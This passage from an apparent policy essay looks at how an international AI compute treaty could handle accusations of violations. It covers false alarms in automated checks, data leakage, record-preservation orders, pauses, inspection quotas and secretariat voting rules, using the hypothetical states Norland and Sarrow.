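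Automatic checks would also produce false alarms, which a hostile government could use as pretexts. Cankaya notes that a failed match doesn't show whether somebody cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the software misjudged an unusual case. The system would screen millions of computing jobs a day. If it screened five million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. Norland could choose one that occurred during a trade dispute and use it to justify an accusation.

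An accusation based on a real mismatch would not be frivolous, and its evidence would not be secret. But ignoring mismatches would let a cheat pass off violations as glitches. Cankaya wants engineers to find the common false alarms before the system goes into use, and the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and decide whether it was error or malice. How to design those investigations is still an open problem.

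Publishing the normal rate of false alarms would help. If every member knew that Hall 7 usually produced two a week, Norland would find it harder to present one as evidence of a violation.

### Daley's doubts

Daley's main requirement for AI monitoring is *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the fact of compliance from everything else an observer might learn, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls some leakage of other information irreducible, and says it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of leading AI developers could meet the requirement against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six verification tasks, all much narrower than verifying a whole treaty.

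Even a series of reports confirming only that a data centre complied may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and an analyst could combine the reports with data on power use, job advertisements and satellite pictures. AI will improve such analysis, so a state must also consider what a rival could later learn from data stored today.

Norland could exploit this by making an accusation about a different hall every week, never expecting to find a violation, and learning a little from each answer. A limit on requests would therefore help prevent spying even if no inspector entered a building. The staff could also mix Norland's requests with routine checks, so that Norland couldn't tell which result answered its question.

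Daley fears that these problems make one another worse. Sarrow worries about spying and provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Politicians in Norland use that doubt to demand more access, which makes Sarrow worry more. Better monitoring can add to the problem because it also makes spying easier. This cycle would help a pretextual accuser, who can treat any refusal as suspicious and dismiss any concession as inadequate.

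To slow the loop, Daley suggests that the two sides jointly test their monitoring tools before negotiating, and that a trusted panel test claims about how a state might cheat. He also wants limits on how long anyone keeps data. Those limits conflict somewhat with Cankaya's plan, which lets investigators reanalyse old records with better software. Letting the accused keep the data while the verifier holds only hashes is a reasonable compromise, since Norland can't analyse data it doesn't have.

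### Steps that Sarrow can undo

Some responses to an accusation, most clearly an order to preserve records, do so little harm that they don't need much evidence. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data that people send to a large AI model adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. A treaty could make preservation automatic for any request that names a site and a period. Even the minister with the anonymous post could then trigger it, since the burden on Sarrow would be some disk space.

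A pause is more serious. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases a verifier could demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI chips during an investigation of a suspected violation. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so they can resume with little lost work. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $2 an hour per chip, stopping Hall 7 for 96 hours would waste about $1.9 million.

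A government that wanted to slow a competitor's AI industry might willingly cause that delay. With 20 pauses of four days each, Sarrow would lose 80 days a year. A pause should therefore end automatically after perhaps 48 hours unless the records show a mismatch, and nobody should be able to stop the same run twice without new evidence. A pause should also leave running any chips that hospitals or other users depend on. Pauses work only at sites that Sarrow admits to having.

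The treaty could also make stronger measures depend on how much Norland reveals. If Norland named only a place and a period, the records would be preserved and checked. To get a pause before the check was finished, Norland would have to play the recording to the staff. An honest accuser could then decide whether the extra speed was worth the risk to its source.

Suppose Sarrow has Cankaya's system and the sealed computers need a day. Norland files its request on Monday at noon, and the order to preserve records takes effect at once. If the accusation is true, the run is about a third complete by noon on Tuesday, and the samples show work that isn't in Sarrow's log. The staff then order a pause. If the accusation is invented, the samples match the log and Hall 7 never stops. The result depends on equipment that nobody has built yet, but in both cases it is better than the result of any of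 the four procedures in the table.

### An agreement between the United States and China

The assumptions here are that only these two countries belong to the agreement, that each can spy on the other, and that neither will show its intercepts to outsiders. Voting rules then provide almost no check on accusations, because either the accused has a veto or the accuser decides alone. The same problem applies to a finding of non-compliance or a penalty for abusive accusations.

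A quota of inspections would better suit accusers who hold secret evidence. Each country could demand a fixed number a year, say five, without a vote or an explanation. It could choose the sites using secret intelligence without revealing it. A country that used an inspection on a pretext would have one fewer for a real suspicion, which would give it a reason not to abuse the quota without anyone having to judge its motives. But this would not stop a country from using all five to spy, so inspectors should begin with records or a count of chips.

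Agreeing on the number of inspections could be hard. Daley recalls that early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Washington and Moscow later accepted intrusive checks. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements on how thoroughly members can check one another. The 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored 58.69 out of 100, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, though the numbers depend on weights the researchers chose. The paper attributes high scores such as START I's mainly to political symmetry, since both countries had the same reasons to demand checks and the same ability to insist on them.

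The United States and China may not see themselves as evenly matched in AI. Daley's case for monitoring assumes that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If either does, it has little reason to give its rival any warning, and no safeguards would persuade it to join the agreement.

### A broad agreement

With dozens of members, most of them unable to gather their own intelligence, a secretariat becomes much more useful. It could hear evidence that Norland would never show to a full council, and it could run the sealed computers for countries that can't supply their own. The following division of work is an inference from the older treaties, since no agreement has combined these checks:

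- At a declared data centre, the staff could start a records check without a vote, because the check exposes little.
- At an undeclared site, a blocking rule would suit a visit to count chips. The council would have 12 hours to stop it, and the host would have to open the site within 24.
- An approval rule would suit letting people read code or watch a laboratory at work. This exposes the most, and once the records are safe and the chips are off, the council can afford to take 96 hours.
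- Only the council could make a finding of non-compliance. It should need two thirds of its members, and should not rely on anything that the accused had no chance to answer.

Penalties for false accusations should be narrow, because a council that can't see the evidence would often mistake an honest error for a lie. Proven forgery is the clearest case for a penalty, and the forger could lose the right to request inspections for a few years.

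This arrangement depends heavily on the staff's independence. A few powerful members would supply most of the tips and perhaps most of the money, and could try to remove a director who dismissed their evidence. If the staff lack protection against that, the treaty should let them check records and count chips but allow only the council to order a pause, even though a vote might come too late to stop a three-day run.

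Small countries would gain the most from records that anyone can test. If a great power accused a small country on the basis of a secret intercept, the country could use these records to answer within a day, even with no intelligence service or allies on the council, as long as the accusation concerned a building it had declared. Without the records, it would have to hope that other governments believed it over its accuser.
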